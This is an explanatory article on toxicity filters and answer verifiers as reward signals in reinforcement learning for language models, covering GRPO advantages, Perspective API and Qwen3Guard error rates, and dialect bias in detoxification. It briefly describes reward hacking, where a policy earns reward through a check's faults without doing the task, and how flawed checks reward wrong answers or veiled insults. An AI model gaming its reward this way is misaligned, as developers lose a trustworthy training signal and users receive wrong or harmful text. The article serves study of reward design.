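# Toxicity filters and syntax or logic checkers as reward components in language model training

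## How an automatic check becomes a training signal

A large language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts, give a probability to every possible next token, and the software draws one. Most of what a model can do comes from pre-training, in which it learns to predict the next token in a very large body of existing text. Developers then train it further, for example by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes text, a procedure scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring text more probable.

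People can score a model's outputs, but a training run produces too many for annotators to read. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes a run of 10,400 steps with 512 outputs per step, or more than five million outputs in total. Programs therefore do most of the scoring.

Some of these programs are toxicity filters, trained classifiers that estimate whether a text is abusive, hateful or otherwise harmful. Others are checkers, which use fixed rules to test whether an output has a given formal property, such as being code that parses or a proof that is valid. Engineers built both kinds for other jobs, such as moderating comments and compiling software, but reinforcement learning uses their outputs to change the model.

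### One training step

The model being trained is called the policy. For each prompt, it assigns a probability to every possible output. The reward is the number that training is meant to increase, and it is often a sum. A reward component is an automatic score used in the reward, alone or with others.

A widely used algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. A step begins with a batch of prompts. For each prompt the policy writes a group of different outputs, 64 in DeepSeekMath and 16 in DeepSeek-R1. The check scores every output. The algorithm then compares each output with the others in its group and computes an advantage, A, from its reward, r:

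A = (r − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Suppose the prompt is an equation to solve, the policy writes eight answers, and the check gives 1 to two of them and 0 to the other six. The mean is 2/8 = 0.25. The squared distance from the mean is 0.5625 for an accepted answer and 0.0625 for a rejected one. Over all eight answers these add up to 1.5, their average is 0.1875, and the square root of that average, the standard deviation, is 0.433. So each accepted answer has an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = +1.73, and each rejected answer (0 − 0.25)/0.433 = −0.58. (These figures follow *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) in averaging over the full group. Software that divides by seven instead of eight gets 0.463, and advantages of +1.62 and −0.54. Nothing below turns on the choice.)

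In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert describes the update as the direction in which the weights must move to make an output more probable, multiplied by a number for how good the output was. GRPO uses the advantage as that number. A positive advantage makes the output more probable and a negative one makes it less probable, while a clipping rule limits how far a single batch can move the weights. Every token of an output gets the same advantage, so if an accepted solution contains a mistake halfway through, the update reinforces the mistake along with the rest.

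Lambert notes that dividing by the standard deviation gives more weight to prompts on which nearly all answers pass or nearly all fail, and that some researchers have proposed dropping the division for that reason. When four of eight answers are accepted, the advantages are +1 and −1. When only one is accepted, it gets +2.65 and the other seven get −0.38 each. Dropping the division would put less weight on hard questions that the policy has only just begun to solve. But keeping it means that if an imperfect check mistakenly accepts a single answer to a hard prompt, that answer gets the largest advantage possible in a group of eight.

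If all eight outputs get the same score, every reward equals the mean, every advantage is zero, and the policy learns nothing from that prompt. *RePO* (2025) points out that this happens mostly when a task is far too easy or far too hard, or when the policy's outputs have grown too similar. A check is therefore useful only where it gives different scores to the policy's current outputs. Hugging Face's tutorial *Detoxifying a Language Model using PPO*, which uses an older algorithm, works around a similar shortage of signal. Its training set keeps only prompts with a toxicity score above 0.3, so that the model will write toxic text often enough to give the filter something to penalise.

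If training used only the reward, the policy could drift toward any text that scores well, even text that no longer resembles its earlier writing. GRPO in its original form therefore subtracts a penalty for drifting from a reference model, a frozen copy of the policy from before the training. The penalty is an estimate of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. For each token, *DeepSeekMath* takes the ratio x of the reference model's probability to the policy's and computes x − log x − 1, which is zero when the two probabilities are equal and grows as x moves away from 1 in either direction. The penalty is multiplied by a coefficient, which was 0.04 in DeepSeekMath and 0.001 in DeepSeek-R1. The developers of DeepSeek-R1 also replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps. According to Lambert, many recipes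 for training reasoning now leave the penalty out entirely. The accuracy of the check then matters more, because less in the objective keeps the policy near its starting point when the check is wrong.

### Where the score comes from

*DeepSeek-R1* is a convenient case because its pipeline draws on three quite different sources of reward.

For mathematics, code and logic, the developers used rules. A program compares the final answer with an answer key or runs the code against test cases, and a format check looks for the tags that should enclose the model's reasoning. The accuracy and format scores are added with equal weight. A match with the answer key does not guarantee a sound argument. This difference between what a check tests and what its designers wanted is called the specification gap.

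The safety classifier was trained on 106,000 prompts with responses labelled "safe" or "unsafe" under written guidelines, and it learned to judge each response individually. It generalises from these examples rather than applying an explicit rule for what counts as unsafe, so its verdict on an unfamiliar kind of text is a guess, though often a good one.

For helpfulness, the developers trained a preference model, which learns from comparisons to estimate which of two answers a reader would favour. The data were 66,000 pairs of answers, each pair answering the same question. An earlier model, DeepSeek-V3, rather than people, compared the answers in each pair four times with their order shuffled, and the developers kept only pairs with a clear difference in score. A high score from the preference model is not evidence that an answer is harmless or correct.

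People disagree about how far to trust a rule over a trained model. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, recommends rules wherever the task allows them, because a program takes very little compute, returns the same score every time, and flattery does not affect its score. DeepSeek's developers did not use neural reward models for reasoning tasks because they had seen reward hacking, in which the policy gains reward through a fault in the check without doing the intended task. I think the strongest argument for rules is that an engineer can read one and work out what it rewards. Repeatability seems a weaker argument, because a frozen classifier also gives the same text nearly the same score each time.

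Readable rules can still be wrong. Gupta and Joshi (2026) start *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, from the observation that a string comparison may treat "1/2" and "0.5" as different answers. They use the word "verifier" for any rule or model that accepts or rejects an output as correct during training. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses a verifier's result, usually 1 or 0, as the reward.

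### Three jobs for one filter

The same toxicity filter can do three jobs, and only one of them makes it a reward component.

Developers can run a filter over a collection of text before training and discard what it flags. This affects the model indirectly, by changing the text it is trained on. The filter does not check the model's own output, so the model has no chance to adapt to it.

Developers can also place the filter between a finished model and its users. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a family of guard models, which are language models trained to label prompts or responses as safe or unsafe under a written policy. One version, Stream Qwen3Guard, labels each token of a response as it is generated, so an operator can stop the response midway. This requires no retraining of the model being filtered, so that model's tendencies do not change, and the blocked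 text would reach users if the filter were removed.

The third use of a filter is as a reward. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* uses labels from another version, Generative Qwen3Guard, as feedback in reinforcement learning. The filter judges the policy's own outputs, and training updates the weights based on those judgements. This is the only one of the three uses that directly changes what the model tends to write, and the change remains after the filter is removed, including the effects of the filter's mistakes. When the reward misses an insult, training makes similar insults more likely on later prompts, whereas a miss by a run-time filter lets through only that insult.

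### Measuring a check, and naming its errors

Precision and recall are the usual measures of a check. Precision is the share of the outputs it flags that are flagged correctly. Recall is the share of the outputs it should flag that it actually flags. Suppose a toxicity filter receives 1,000 texts, 50 of them toxic. If it flags 60 texts and 40 of those are toxic, its precision is 40/60, or 67%, and its recall is 40/50, or 80%.

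The two trade off against each other, and how to balance them is partly a question of policy. Qwen3Guard has a middle label, "controversial", for text whose harm depends on context. An operator can count such text as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode). On the prompts of one public test set, ToxicChat, the largest model's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, is 82.8 in loose mode and 68.9 in strict mode. On another, Aegis, it is 76.0 in loose mode and 91.4 in strict mode. All four measurements use the same weights, but the test sets' makers and the operator drew the line between safe and unsafe in different places.

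Neither measure captures harms that a check does not score. Coverage is the range of harms, requirements, languages and contexts that a check scores. For responses, Qwen3Guard's policy lists eight categories, including violence, self-harm, personal data and copyright. A confidently wrong drug dosage falls under none of them on a plain reading, so a model could give many such dosages without losing reward. Stated coverage can also make a check look broader than it is. Qwen3Guard's developers claim support for 119 languages, but 13 languages make up about 94% of the training data.

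In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) uses "coverage" more narrowly, to mean the share of inputs on which a verifier returns any verdict instead of crashing or timing out. When given correct answers in altered but equivalent notation, one of the four mathematics verifiers in that audit returned a verdict on 87.3%, accepted all of those, and crashed on the rest. A training loop has to assign some reward when a verdict is missing, and if that reward is 0, a crash on a correct answer does the same harm as a rejection.

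The word "positive" means different things for the two kinds of check. For a toxicity filter, a positive is usually a text it flags, so a false positive is a harmless text that gets flagged. For a verifier, a positive is an answer it passes. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses "false positive" for a wrong answer that earns the reward, which is the opposite kind of mistake. Usage varies even among filters, and the Qwen Team calls its safe training prompts positive and its unsafe ones negative.

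The terms "false acceptance" and "false rejection" have the same meaning for any kind of check. A false acceptance rewards a bad output, and a false rejection penalises a good one.

| | Toxicity filter | Verifier |
|---|---|---|
| What it singles out | texts it flags | answers it passes |
| False acceptance | a toxic text passes, which lowers recall | a wrong answer passes, which lowers precision |
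| False rejection | a harmless text fails, which lowers precision | a right answer fails, which lowers recall |

As the table shows, precision describes what an answer checker passes but what a toxicity filter flags, a difference that is easy to miss when reading published figures. Gupta and Joshi report that rule-based answer checkers reach a precision of at least 0.99 on mathematics, with an average recall of 0.86 to 0.93. These checkers therefore pass very few wrong answers, but they reject 7% to 14% of right ones on average. Nearly everything a toxicity filter with a precision of 0.99 flags is toxic, but the filter may still pass half of the toxic text it receives, and training would reward all the toxic text it passed.

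Return to the group of eight, and let the correct answer to the equation be 10,000. One output gives 10,000, another gives 10,001, and six are far off. A verifier in Xin's audit treats two numbers as equal if they differ by no more than one part in ten thousand, so it accepts both 10,000 and 10,001. The right answer gets +1.73 and so does the wrong one. (False rejections can be as petty. With some of the verifiers, a right answer followed by a full stop fails and gets the same reward of 0 as a wrong one.)

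Now suppose the prompt asks for a comment about a new colleague from abroad, and a toxicity filter gives a reward of 1 to any text it does not flag. The filter flags six outputs that contain slurs. Another output is a friendly welcome. The last says that people like her are fine for the cleaning work but should be kept away from the accounts. It contains no slurs or profanity, and we assume the filter passes it. The welcome and the insult then both get +1.73.

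The update uses only the score, so it can't distinguish these cases. Egashira and colleagues therefore separate the average verifier reward, which the imperfect check gives and training raises, from the average oracle reward, which a perfect check would give. Outside controlled experiments, a perfect check is usually too expensive or does not exist, so developers watch the verifier reward, which rises as the policy writes 10,001 or the insults more often.

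## What a toxicity score measures

A toxicity score depends on a series of decisions. Someone defines toxicity, annotators apply the definition to example texts, and a classifier learns to predict their labels. The classifier then gives each new text a score, and a threshold determines whether the text counts as toxic. A developer who uses that result as a reward adopts all of these decisions, most of which other people made for other purposes.

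Perspective API is the best documented case. Jigsaw, a unit of Google, launched it in 2017 as a free web service. Other programs send it text, and it returns scores between 0 and 1 for toxicity and for narrower attributes such as insult and threat. News sites used it to moderate comments, and by 2021 it handled 500 million requests a day. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) found 241 papers that use or study it, including 61 that used it to evaluate language models and 29 that used it to filter training text.

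### From a definition to labels

*The fabrics of machine moderation* (Rieder and Skop, 2021) traces Perspective API to a meeting between Jigsaw's developers and women targeted by the Gamergate harassment campaign. The developers concluded that abuse drives people out of conversations, and they built that effect into their concept of toxicity. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and "likely to make someone leave a discussion".

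It is uncertain whether toxic comments make people leave a discussion. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues cite an experiment in which removing toxic posts from social media feeds reduced the time people spent there, and an observational study in which toxic Twitter conversations grew larger and deeper than others. But these results describe users on average, and Jigsaw was concerned with the person under attack, who may well leave while onlookers stay. The evidence does count against treating the tendency to make people leave as a fixed property of a text, since readers can differ in whether the same text drives them away.

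The classifier was trained on labels from annotators who used a different definition from the public one. According to Rieder and Skop, the annotators' instructions described a toxic comment as rude, disrespectful, unreasonable "or otherwise somewhat likely to make a user leave a discussion". The public definition requires a comment to be both rude and likely to make someone leave, whereas the instructions accepted either. The comment "That's bullshit, but I can see why you'd think it" is rude, but few people would leave over it, so it is toxic under the instructions and arguably not under the public definition.

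At least ten crowd workers rated each comment on a four-point scale from "very toxic" to "not toxic", without seeing the conversation around it. Jigsaw then merged the ratings into one label, which hides who disagreed with whom. Kumar, Kelley and colleagues surveyed 17,280 people for *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* and found that young adults, people who identify as LGBTQ+ and people who had experienced harassment were more likely than others to call a random comment toxic. So a different pool of raters would have produced different labels, and Jigsaw did not publish the demographics of its raters.

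### From labels to a number

The first version of the classifier counted the words in a comment and ignored their order. A later version represented each word by a list of numbers that reflects how people use it in a large body of text, and passed the sequence to a neural network. In both versions, certain words and combinations of words raise the score.

The score estimates how likely a reader is to perceive the comment as toxic, not how bad the comment is. So a swear word that every reader recognises can score higher than a veiled threat that half of them overlook. A score of 0.5 may mean that readers would split evenly, or that the classifier is unsure about a text on which readers would all agree.

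Researchers disagree about whether a toxicity score is a probability. *RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020) treats it as one because Jigsaw had calibrated the scores, meaning that it had adjusted them to match observed frequencies. Hartmann and colleagues object that Jigsaw normalised the scores against a dataset in which half the texts were toxic. Both points can be true, because scores that match the frequencies in such a dataset can be too high where toxic text is rarer. In the dataset, nine of ten texts that score 0.9 are toxic, which is odds of 9 to 1. If only 1% of texts are toxic, and the texts otherwise resemble those in the dataset, the odds become 9 to 99, and a text that scores 0.9 has about an 8% probability of being toxic.

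Most users then apply a threshold. Gehman and colleagues counted a text as toxic above 0.5, and other researchers chose 0.7, often without reporting it. The choice of threshold can matter more than the choice of classifier. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) tested Perspective and four other commercial moderation services on ToxiGen, a partly machine-written dataset of hateful and harmless statements about minorities, in which the hate is mostly implicit. Perspective missed 75.4% of the hateful statements and flagged only 1.2% of the harmless ones. Its AUC was 82.9%, so a randomly chosen hateful statement had about an 83% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Many of the missed statements therefore scored higher than most of the harmless ones but still fell below the threshold. Using the raw score as the reward preserves this ordering, which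 is lost if the score is first converted to 0 or 1.

*RealToxicityPrompts* found that Perspective agreed with human judgement less often on model-written text than on web text. Three of the paper's authors judged 100 texts of each kind by hand. They agreed with Perspective on 88% of the web documents but 80% of the texts written by GPT-2, an early language model, and the correlation between their judgements and the scores fell from 0.83 to 0.65. The samples are small, but the drop is a concern for training, where the scored text comes from a model. Perspective also scored only the first 501 characters of each input, roughly 80 words, and its published documentation did not mention this. If the score were used as a reward, an insult after that point would not lower the reward.

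### Retraining and closure

Jigsaw retrained the classifier from time to time, partly to correct known faults, and did not let users keep an older version. RealToxicityPrompts made the effect of retraining measurable. To build it, Gehman and colleagues took 100,000 sentences from a large collection of web text, 25,000 from each quarter of Perspective's range of scores. They cut each sentence in half and scored both halves. Researchers use the first half as a prompt and measure how often a language model continues it with toxic text.

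In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) rescored the same text with Perspective in February 2023. About 10,000 prompts rated toxic in 2020 were now rated non-toxic, and 232 had changed from non-toxic to toxic. The paper reports a 49% fall in toxic prompts, but its counts, 21,744 before and 11,676 after, give 46%. Of the 25,000 full sentences that had scored 0.75 or more, about 5,000 still did.

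They also rescored the outputs of 37 language models in HELM, a public benchmark that was then about six months old. The share of toxic outputs changed for 13 models, which shifted 24 places in the ranking. One OpenAI model rose from 35th to 23rd, although its outputs were the same.

The newer scores were not necessarily worse, since Jigsaw had been trying to reduce false alarms and many of the 10,000 prompts may never have deserved their label. But a developer who compared a model's toxicity score from 2020 with its successor's from 2023 could have reported an improvement that came entirely from Jigsaw's changes to its scoring. An unannounced change during a training run would also alter what the model was rewarded for.

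Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as Perspective's last day and offers no direct help with moving to another tool. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues have released Perspective scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets, so researchers can still compare a new classifier with Perspective on those texts. After the shutdown, however, nobody will be able to score new outputs with Perspective, so experiments that used it as a reward will be impossible to repeat.

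### Guard models and their policies

Developers who need a safety reward now tend to use guard models, which receive context along with the text they judge. The input to Qwen3Guard, for instance, includes the categories of harm, the safety policy and the dialogue so far, so the same answer can be rated safe after one question and unsafe after another. Developers can also download an open guard model and freeze it, which prevents silent retraining. Hartmann and colleagues point out that the definition of harm now depends on whoever writes the policy prompt, and that developers track prompt versions no more carefully than Jigsaw tracked versions of its models.

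People also do less of the labelling. According to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, several Qwen language models voted on the label of each unlabelled example, and the developers used a small hand-labelled set as a reference. The votes reached an F1 score above 0.9 on a hand-labelled validation set.

F1 is the usual summary of such a classifier. It is the harmonic mean of precision P and recall R:

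F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

The filter in the previous section's example has a precision of 67% and a recall of 80%, which gives an F1 of 73%. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall and stays close to the lower of the two, so a filter cannot get a high F1 by flagging everything or almost nothing.

The Qwen Team compared its guard with others on public sets of English responses. The table gives F1 scores, in percent, for five of them. Strict mode counts "controversial" text as unsafe.

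| Guard model | HarmBench | XSTest | BeaverTails | WildGuardTest | SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 84.5 | 89.8 | 67.9 | 69.5 | 45.2 |
| WildGuard (7B) | 86.3 | 94.7 | 84.4 | 75.4 | 64.2 |
| Qwen3Guard (8B), strict | 87.2 | 92.1 | 86.6 | 78.9 | 70.5 |
| Qwen3Guard (8B), loose | 86.5 | 93.7 | 85.5 | 77.3 | 64.2 |

The figures depend at least as much on the test set as on the guard model. Llama Guard 3 scores half as high on SafeRLHF as on XSTest.

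A guard's score can vary even more with language. On prompts from RTP-LX, a multilingual test set, WildGuard scores 93.9 in English and 17.3 in Arabic. Qwen3Guard in strict mode scores 92.1 in English and 88.4 in Arabic, and averages 83.9 over 30 less widely tested languages. In loose mode that average drops to 43.9, so the guard must put a lot of harmful text in those languages in its middle category. A developer who trains a multilingual policy with the guard in loose mode would have a much weaker check outside English than the English scores suggest.

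The developers gave the "controversial" label to texts on which two classifiers disagreed. They split their training data in half and trained two classifiers on each half, one with extra safe examples and one with extra unsafe ones. Each pair then labeled the other half. The label therefore marks texts whose classification depends on the mix of safe and unsafe training examples, and it does not by itself show that people disagree about them.

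Qwen3Guard does better on Aegis when it treats controversial prompts as unsafe (strict mode), but better on OpenAI's moderation test set when it treats them as safe (loose mode). On OpenAI's set, its F1 is 68.8 in strict mode and 81.3 in loose mode. A smaller version trained with only "safe" and "unsafe" labels scored 86.1 on Aegis and 70.2 on OpenAI's set. With the third label, "controversial", it could reach 90.9 and 80.2 if someone chose the better mode for each test set.

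That proviso affects the Qwen Team's main result, an average of 90.0 on English prompts, which uses whichever mode did better on each test set. With one mode throughout, the average is 86.2 (strict) or 86.3 (loose), slightly below the 87.0 scored by a rival, PolyGuard-Qwen. The choice of mode matters much less on English responses, which are what a reward scores. Strict mode alone averages 83.6 there, compared with 83.9 using the better mode for each test set and 79.9 for the best rival.

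A low F1 score sometimes mostly reflects a difference between the guard model's policy and the policy behind the test labels. On the Qwen Team's in-house set of Chinese prompts about politically sensitive topics, Qwen3Guard scores 88.6 and Llama Guard 3 scores 19.8. The labels presumably follow Qwen3Guard's policy, which has a category for such topics, so a guard built to another policy could score 19.8 and still work as its developers intended.

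### Errors and disputes

A surprising toxicity score may contradict the tool's own definition of toxicity, or it may involve a case where reasonable people would apply that definition differently. More data can fix the first problem, but for the second, someone has to decide whose interpretation counts.

Toxicity scores are most plainly wrong on sentences that contain identity terms. In Jigsaw's own early tests, Perspective scored "I am a gay man" as toxic because the word "gay" appeared so often in abusive training comments. Jigsaw responded by listing 51 identity terms and adding harmless Wikipedia text that contained them, which worked well for the terms on the list. *Detecting Cross-Geographic Biases in Toxicity Modeling on Social Media* (Ghosh, Jurgens and colleagues, 2021) looked for other terms and found that "You are a Tamilian!" scored 0.74 and "You are a Californian!" scored 0.17,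 though neither sentence is rude. Other services have the same fault in a worse form. *Lost in Moderation* reports that Google's general moderation service flagged 385 of 400 ToxiGen statements about Jewish people, although half of the 400 were harmless.

Perspective API has also scored Hindi insults too low. Ghosh and colleagues put a common Hindi obscenity into an otherwise English sentence and got a score of 0.10, while its English equivalent in the same sentence scored 0.97. A sentence containing "presstitutes", an Indian slur for journalists, scored 0.18, but it scored 0.71 when they replaced the slur with "prostitutes in the press". These results come from single sentences tested on an old version, and Perspective API has since listed Hindi and Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English, among its languages. They still show that a classifier can miss insults outside the vocabulary it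 covers without its users noticing.

Toxicity classifiers also flag African-American English more often than they should. This too is an error, because dialect is not part of the definition of toxicity, but the error may be in the labels. If annotators misread the dialect as hostile, a classifier that reproduces their judgement will look accurate on any test set labelled by similar annotators. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues note that outsiders cannot tell whether the annotators, their instructions or the choice of texts caused the problem, because Jigsaw did not document them.

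Implicit hate is harder to classify. One ToxiGen statement claims that a person's worth depends on the amount of melanin in their skin. It contains no slur, but hardly anyone would deny that it is disrespectful, so a low score is a mistake. The previous section's insult about the new colleague and the accounts, which a filter would presumably pass, is similar. On Civil Comments, a dataset of longer and more explicit human comments, Perspective missed 20.9% of the toxic texts, a far smaller share than on ToxiGen. Some of the gap may exist because hate speech and toxicity are different concepts. Hate speech attacks people for characteristics such as race or religion, and it can do so in a courteous tone that Perspective's definition was not meant to catch. A similar mismatch appears in tweets by members of the US Congress, where Perspective's F1 against human judgements of incivility did not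 exceed 0.33 at any threshold.

All five services in the audit by Hartmann and colleagues flagged too much counterspeech, meaning replies to abuse. Flagging someone who calmly quotes a slur to object to it is an error, probably caused by the quoted word. But "Shut up, you bigot" is toxic under Jigsaw's definition, because it is rude and may well make its target leave the discussion. People who want a filter to pass that reply want it to measure a different concept, one that depends on who started the quarrel.

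Scoring a reclaimed slur requires knowing who is speaking. Members of a group may use a slur among themselves to express solidarity, but the same sentence from an outsider is abuse. A classifier that receives only the sentence has to give both uses the same score, so one score will be wrong however much data the developers collect. A guard model could in principle receive the speaker's identity along with the dialogue, but members of the group would still disagree about whether anyone should use the word. When the score is used as a reward, it is also unclear who counts as the speaker, since a language model writes the sentence.

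Whether a high toxicity score is an error or a matter of dispute can depend on the raters' country. Ghosh and colleagues grouped words by how strongly they raised Perspective's scores, then asked 25 people in each of several countries how offensive the words were. Indian raters found the words that raised moderate scores, such as "muslim" and "feminist", no more offensive than words that barely affected scores, which supports calling the high scores errors. Nigerian raters judged the corresponding group of words more offensive than the researchers had expected.

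### When toxic text is rare

Everything so far concerns how a classifier treats a given text. How far to trust a flag also depends on how common toxic text is. Let p be the share of outputs that are toxic, r the filter's recall, and f the share of harmless outputs that it flags. Then

precision = rp / (rp + f(1 − p))

Suppose the filter catches 90% of toxic outputs and flags 2% of harmless ones, and the policy writes 10,000 outputs. If 1% are toxic, the filter flags 90 of the 100 toxic outputs and 198 of the 9,900 harmless ones, so its precision is 90/288, or 31%. If training lowers the toxic share to 0.1%, the filter flags 9 of the 10 toxic outputs and about 200 of the 9,990 harmless ones, and its precision falls to 4%.

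| Share of outputs that are toxic | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 98% | 94% |
| 1% | 31% | 46% |
| 0.1% | 4% | 8% |

Many published tests match the first row. The datasets in *Lost in Moderation*, for example, were balanced between hateful and harmless text. On Civil Comments, Perspective caught 79.1% of toxic comments and flagged 3.3% of harmless ones, which gives a precision of 96% in a balanced set. If only 1% of the text were toxic, the same two rates would give a precision of 19%. A published precision or F1 is therefore of little use for judging a reward unless the developer also knows how much of the policy's output is toxic. Recall and the rate of false flags transfer better to that output because neither depends directly on the share of toxic text.

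As training makes toxic outputs rarer, a smaller share of the filter's flags are correct, even if the filter never changes. To keep its precision at 31% while toxicity falls from 1% to 0.1% of outputs, the filter would have to flag only 0.2% of harmless outputs instead of 2%.

The algorithm from the previous section makes this problem worse. If the filter flags one output in a group of 16 and the reward is 0 for a flag and 1 otherwise, the flagged output gets an advantage of −3.87 and each of the others gets +0.26. At a toxicity rate of 0.1%, about 96 of every 100 flags fall on harmless text, and the hard cases above suggest that mentions of minorities and minority dialects will be over-represented among them. The policy can learn to avoid this harmless text along with toxic text. The filter's precision would then recover, but only because the policy had stopped writing harmless text that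 the filter flags.

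## Training against a toxicity score

A toxicity filter returns a score, and a developer can turn that score into a reward in several ways. A classifier with two labels first computes a raw number, called a logit, for each label. A formula then converts the two logits into probabilities that add up to 1. If the logit for "toxic" stays at 0 and the logit for "neutral" is z, the probability of "neutral" is

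p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The reward can be z, p, or a threshold reward that is 1 when p exceeds 0.5 and 0 otherwise. The choice changes the differences between the outputs' rewards, and GRPO computes its advantages from those differences. Here are the advantages for a group of four invented outputs.

| Output | Logit | Probability of "neutral" | Advantage, threshold | Advantage, probability | Advantage, logit |
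|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open insult | −2 | 0.12 | −1.73 | −1.72 | −1.45 |
| Blunt disagreement | 2 | 0.88 | +0.58 | +0.37 | −0.23 |
| Polite reply | 4 | 0.98 | +0.58 | +0.65 | +0.38 |
| Bland pleasantry | 7 | 0.999 | +0.58 | +0.70 | +1.30 |

The threshold reward gives the last three outputs the same score. Once the policy stops writing insults, every advantage is zero and training on that prompt has no further effect, which may be what the developer wants.

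When the reward is the probability, training continues past that point. Suppose two of four outputs score 0.98 and the other two score 0.999. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so the advantages are −1 and +1, the same as two insults and two welcomes would get under the threshold. The 0.019 gap may be only classifier noise, but it changes the weights just as much.

The logit magnifies differences between probabilities near 1. The classifier gives the blunt disagreement an 88% chance of being harmless, but its reward is still below the group's average, so training makes it less likely. The logit also has no upper limit, so the policy can always increase its reward by writing something blander.

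Hugging Face's detoxification tutorial compares three rewards, which are the probability of "neutral", the logarithm of the toxicity score and the raw logit of "neutral". It uses the logit because training converged most smoothly with it, and leaves the effects on fairness and diversity for others to check.

Whichever form the reward takes, text unrelated to the task can earn it. In *Text Detoxification*, Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained models with GRPO to rewrite toxic comments without changing their meaning. The reward was the probability that the rewrite is non-toxic, multiplied by a coefficient, plus a measure of its similarity in meaning to the original. Results for an earlier system, DetoxLLM, show why the similarity term matters. Its rewrites passed a toxicity classifier 95.4% of the time, as often as human rewrites, but scored 59.2 out of 100 for similarity to the originals,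 compared with 77.3 for the human rewrites.

### Early experiments

The early experiments used small models such as GPT-2. Faal and Schmitt (2022), in *Reward Modeling for Mitigating Toxicity in Transformer-Based Language Models*, describe a method called Reinforce-Detoxify. Its reward was

R = toxicity reward − β log(π / π₀)

A classifier gave a positive reward for non-toxic text and a negative reward for toxic text. Here π is the probability of the output under the policy, and π₀ is its probability under the original model. The second term penalizes drift, like the penalty in GRPO. The coefficient β rose when the policy drifted past a set distance from the original model and fell when it stayed closer.

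Faal and Schmitt tested the trained model on prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, with 20 continuations per prompt. The share of toxic prompts that led to at least one continuation Perspective scored at 0.5 or more fell from 70% before training to 4% after. For non-toxic prompts, the share fell from 23% to 0.5%.

*Quark*, published the same year by Lu, Welleck and colleagues, used Perspective's score as the reward but kept only the ranking of outputs. It sorted the model's outputs into five equal groups by score, put a marker for the group in front of each output, and trained the model to predict the text after the marker, with a penalty for drifting from the original model. At test time the model received the marker of the least toxic group. Ranking avoids relying on the distances between scores, but it also discards information about whether the best group is low in toxicity or only less toxic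 than the rest.

The share of 10,000 non-toxic prompts that produced at least one toxic continuation in 25 attempts fell from 52% to 3.5%. The text stayed fluent as measured by perplexity, which is lower when a language model can predict the text more easily. Perplexity rose from 11.3 to 12.5, while older detoxification methods raised it above 30.

Perspective supplied both the reward and the toxicity results in that experiment, so the ratings by people are better evidence. Raters who compared single outputs from Quark and the original GPT-2 found Quark's less toxic in 21% of pairs and GPT-2's less toxic in 7%. When they compared Quark with a model that had simply received more training on non-toxic text, they found each less toxic in 12% of pairs. By Perspective's count, that other model produced toxic text for 36% of prompts, ten times Quark's share. Perspective's count uses the worst of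 25 outputs per prompt, while a rater reads one output from each model and so would seldom see rare toxic outputs. On story prompts, which Quark had not trained on, raters favoured Quark over the other model by 16% to 10%.

Hugging Face's tutorial applied the same idea to larger models. The mean toxicity score on 400 samples fell from 0.188 to 0.092 for a model with 2.7 billion weights, but only from 0.170 to 0.151 for one with 6 billion. The larger model's scores have a standard deviation of about 0.3, so the standard error of the difference is about 0.02, and chance alone could easily produce a fall of that size. According to the tutorial, the largest models can collapse if the learning rate is too high.

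### Costs for minority dialects and topics

The best evidence on the drawbacks of detoxification comes from two 2021 papers, neither of which used reinforcement learning. They cover methods that reduce toxic output by filtering the training data, filtering the model's outputs or adjusting the model during generation. All of these methods depend on a toxicity classifier or on the labels used to train one, so the papers are relevant to any training that uses such a classifier as a reward.

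*Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak and colleagues, 2021) measured how well detoxified versions of GPT-2 still predicted harmless tweets. Two sets of tweets were paired by content, one in African-American English and one in what the paper calls White-Aligned English. A third set mentioned minority identities. One detoxification method raised perplexity 2.1-fold on the White-Aligned tweets and 4.3-fold on the tweets that mentioned minorities. Another method had an adjustable strength, and at the strongest setting tested, perplexity was nearly 400 times higher on African-American English than on White-Aligned English, compared with about three times higher for the original GPT-2.

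Perplexity of that kind measures how well a model predicts text, so Xu and colleagues also had people compare the models' continuations of half-finished tweets. Every detoxified model tended to change the subject when the prompt was in African-American English. Xu and colleagues attribute this to biased toxicity labels, discussed in the previous section.

In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) trained models with 1.4 billion parameters on web text from which they had removed documents with high Perspective scores. The strictest filter kept 22% of the documents, and the resulting model predicted ordinary web text about as well as an unfiltered model a third of its size. Filtering also worsened predictions more for text about some groups than others. The unfiltered model predicted text about actresses and actors equally well, but the filtered models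 were worse on actresses. Among the ethnic groups compared, text about Hispanic Americans was the easiest to predict before filtering, and predictions for it worsened the most.

These averages can understate the damage. Suppose a filter passes only one in ten texts about women but every other text. Each text about women becomes at most ten times less probable. Language-model loss is averaged over tokens, so on a 100-token text it rises by at most ln(10)/100, or 0.023, against a typical loss of about 3.4 on such text. A model could write about women a tenth as often as before with almost no change in its loss. Welbl and colleagues prove the general bound and conclude that a small gap in loss is no evidence of low bias.

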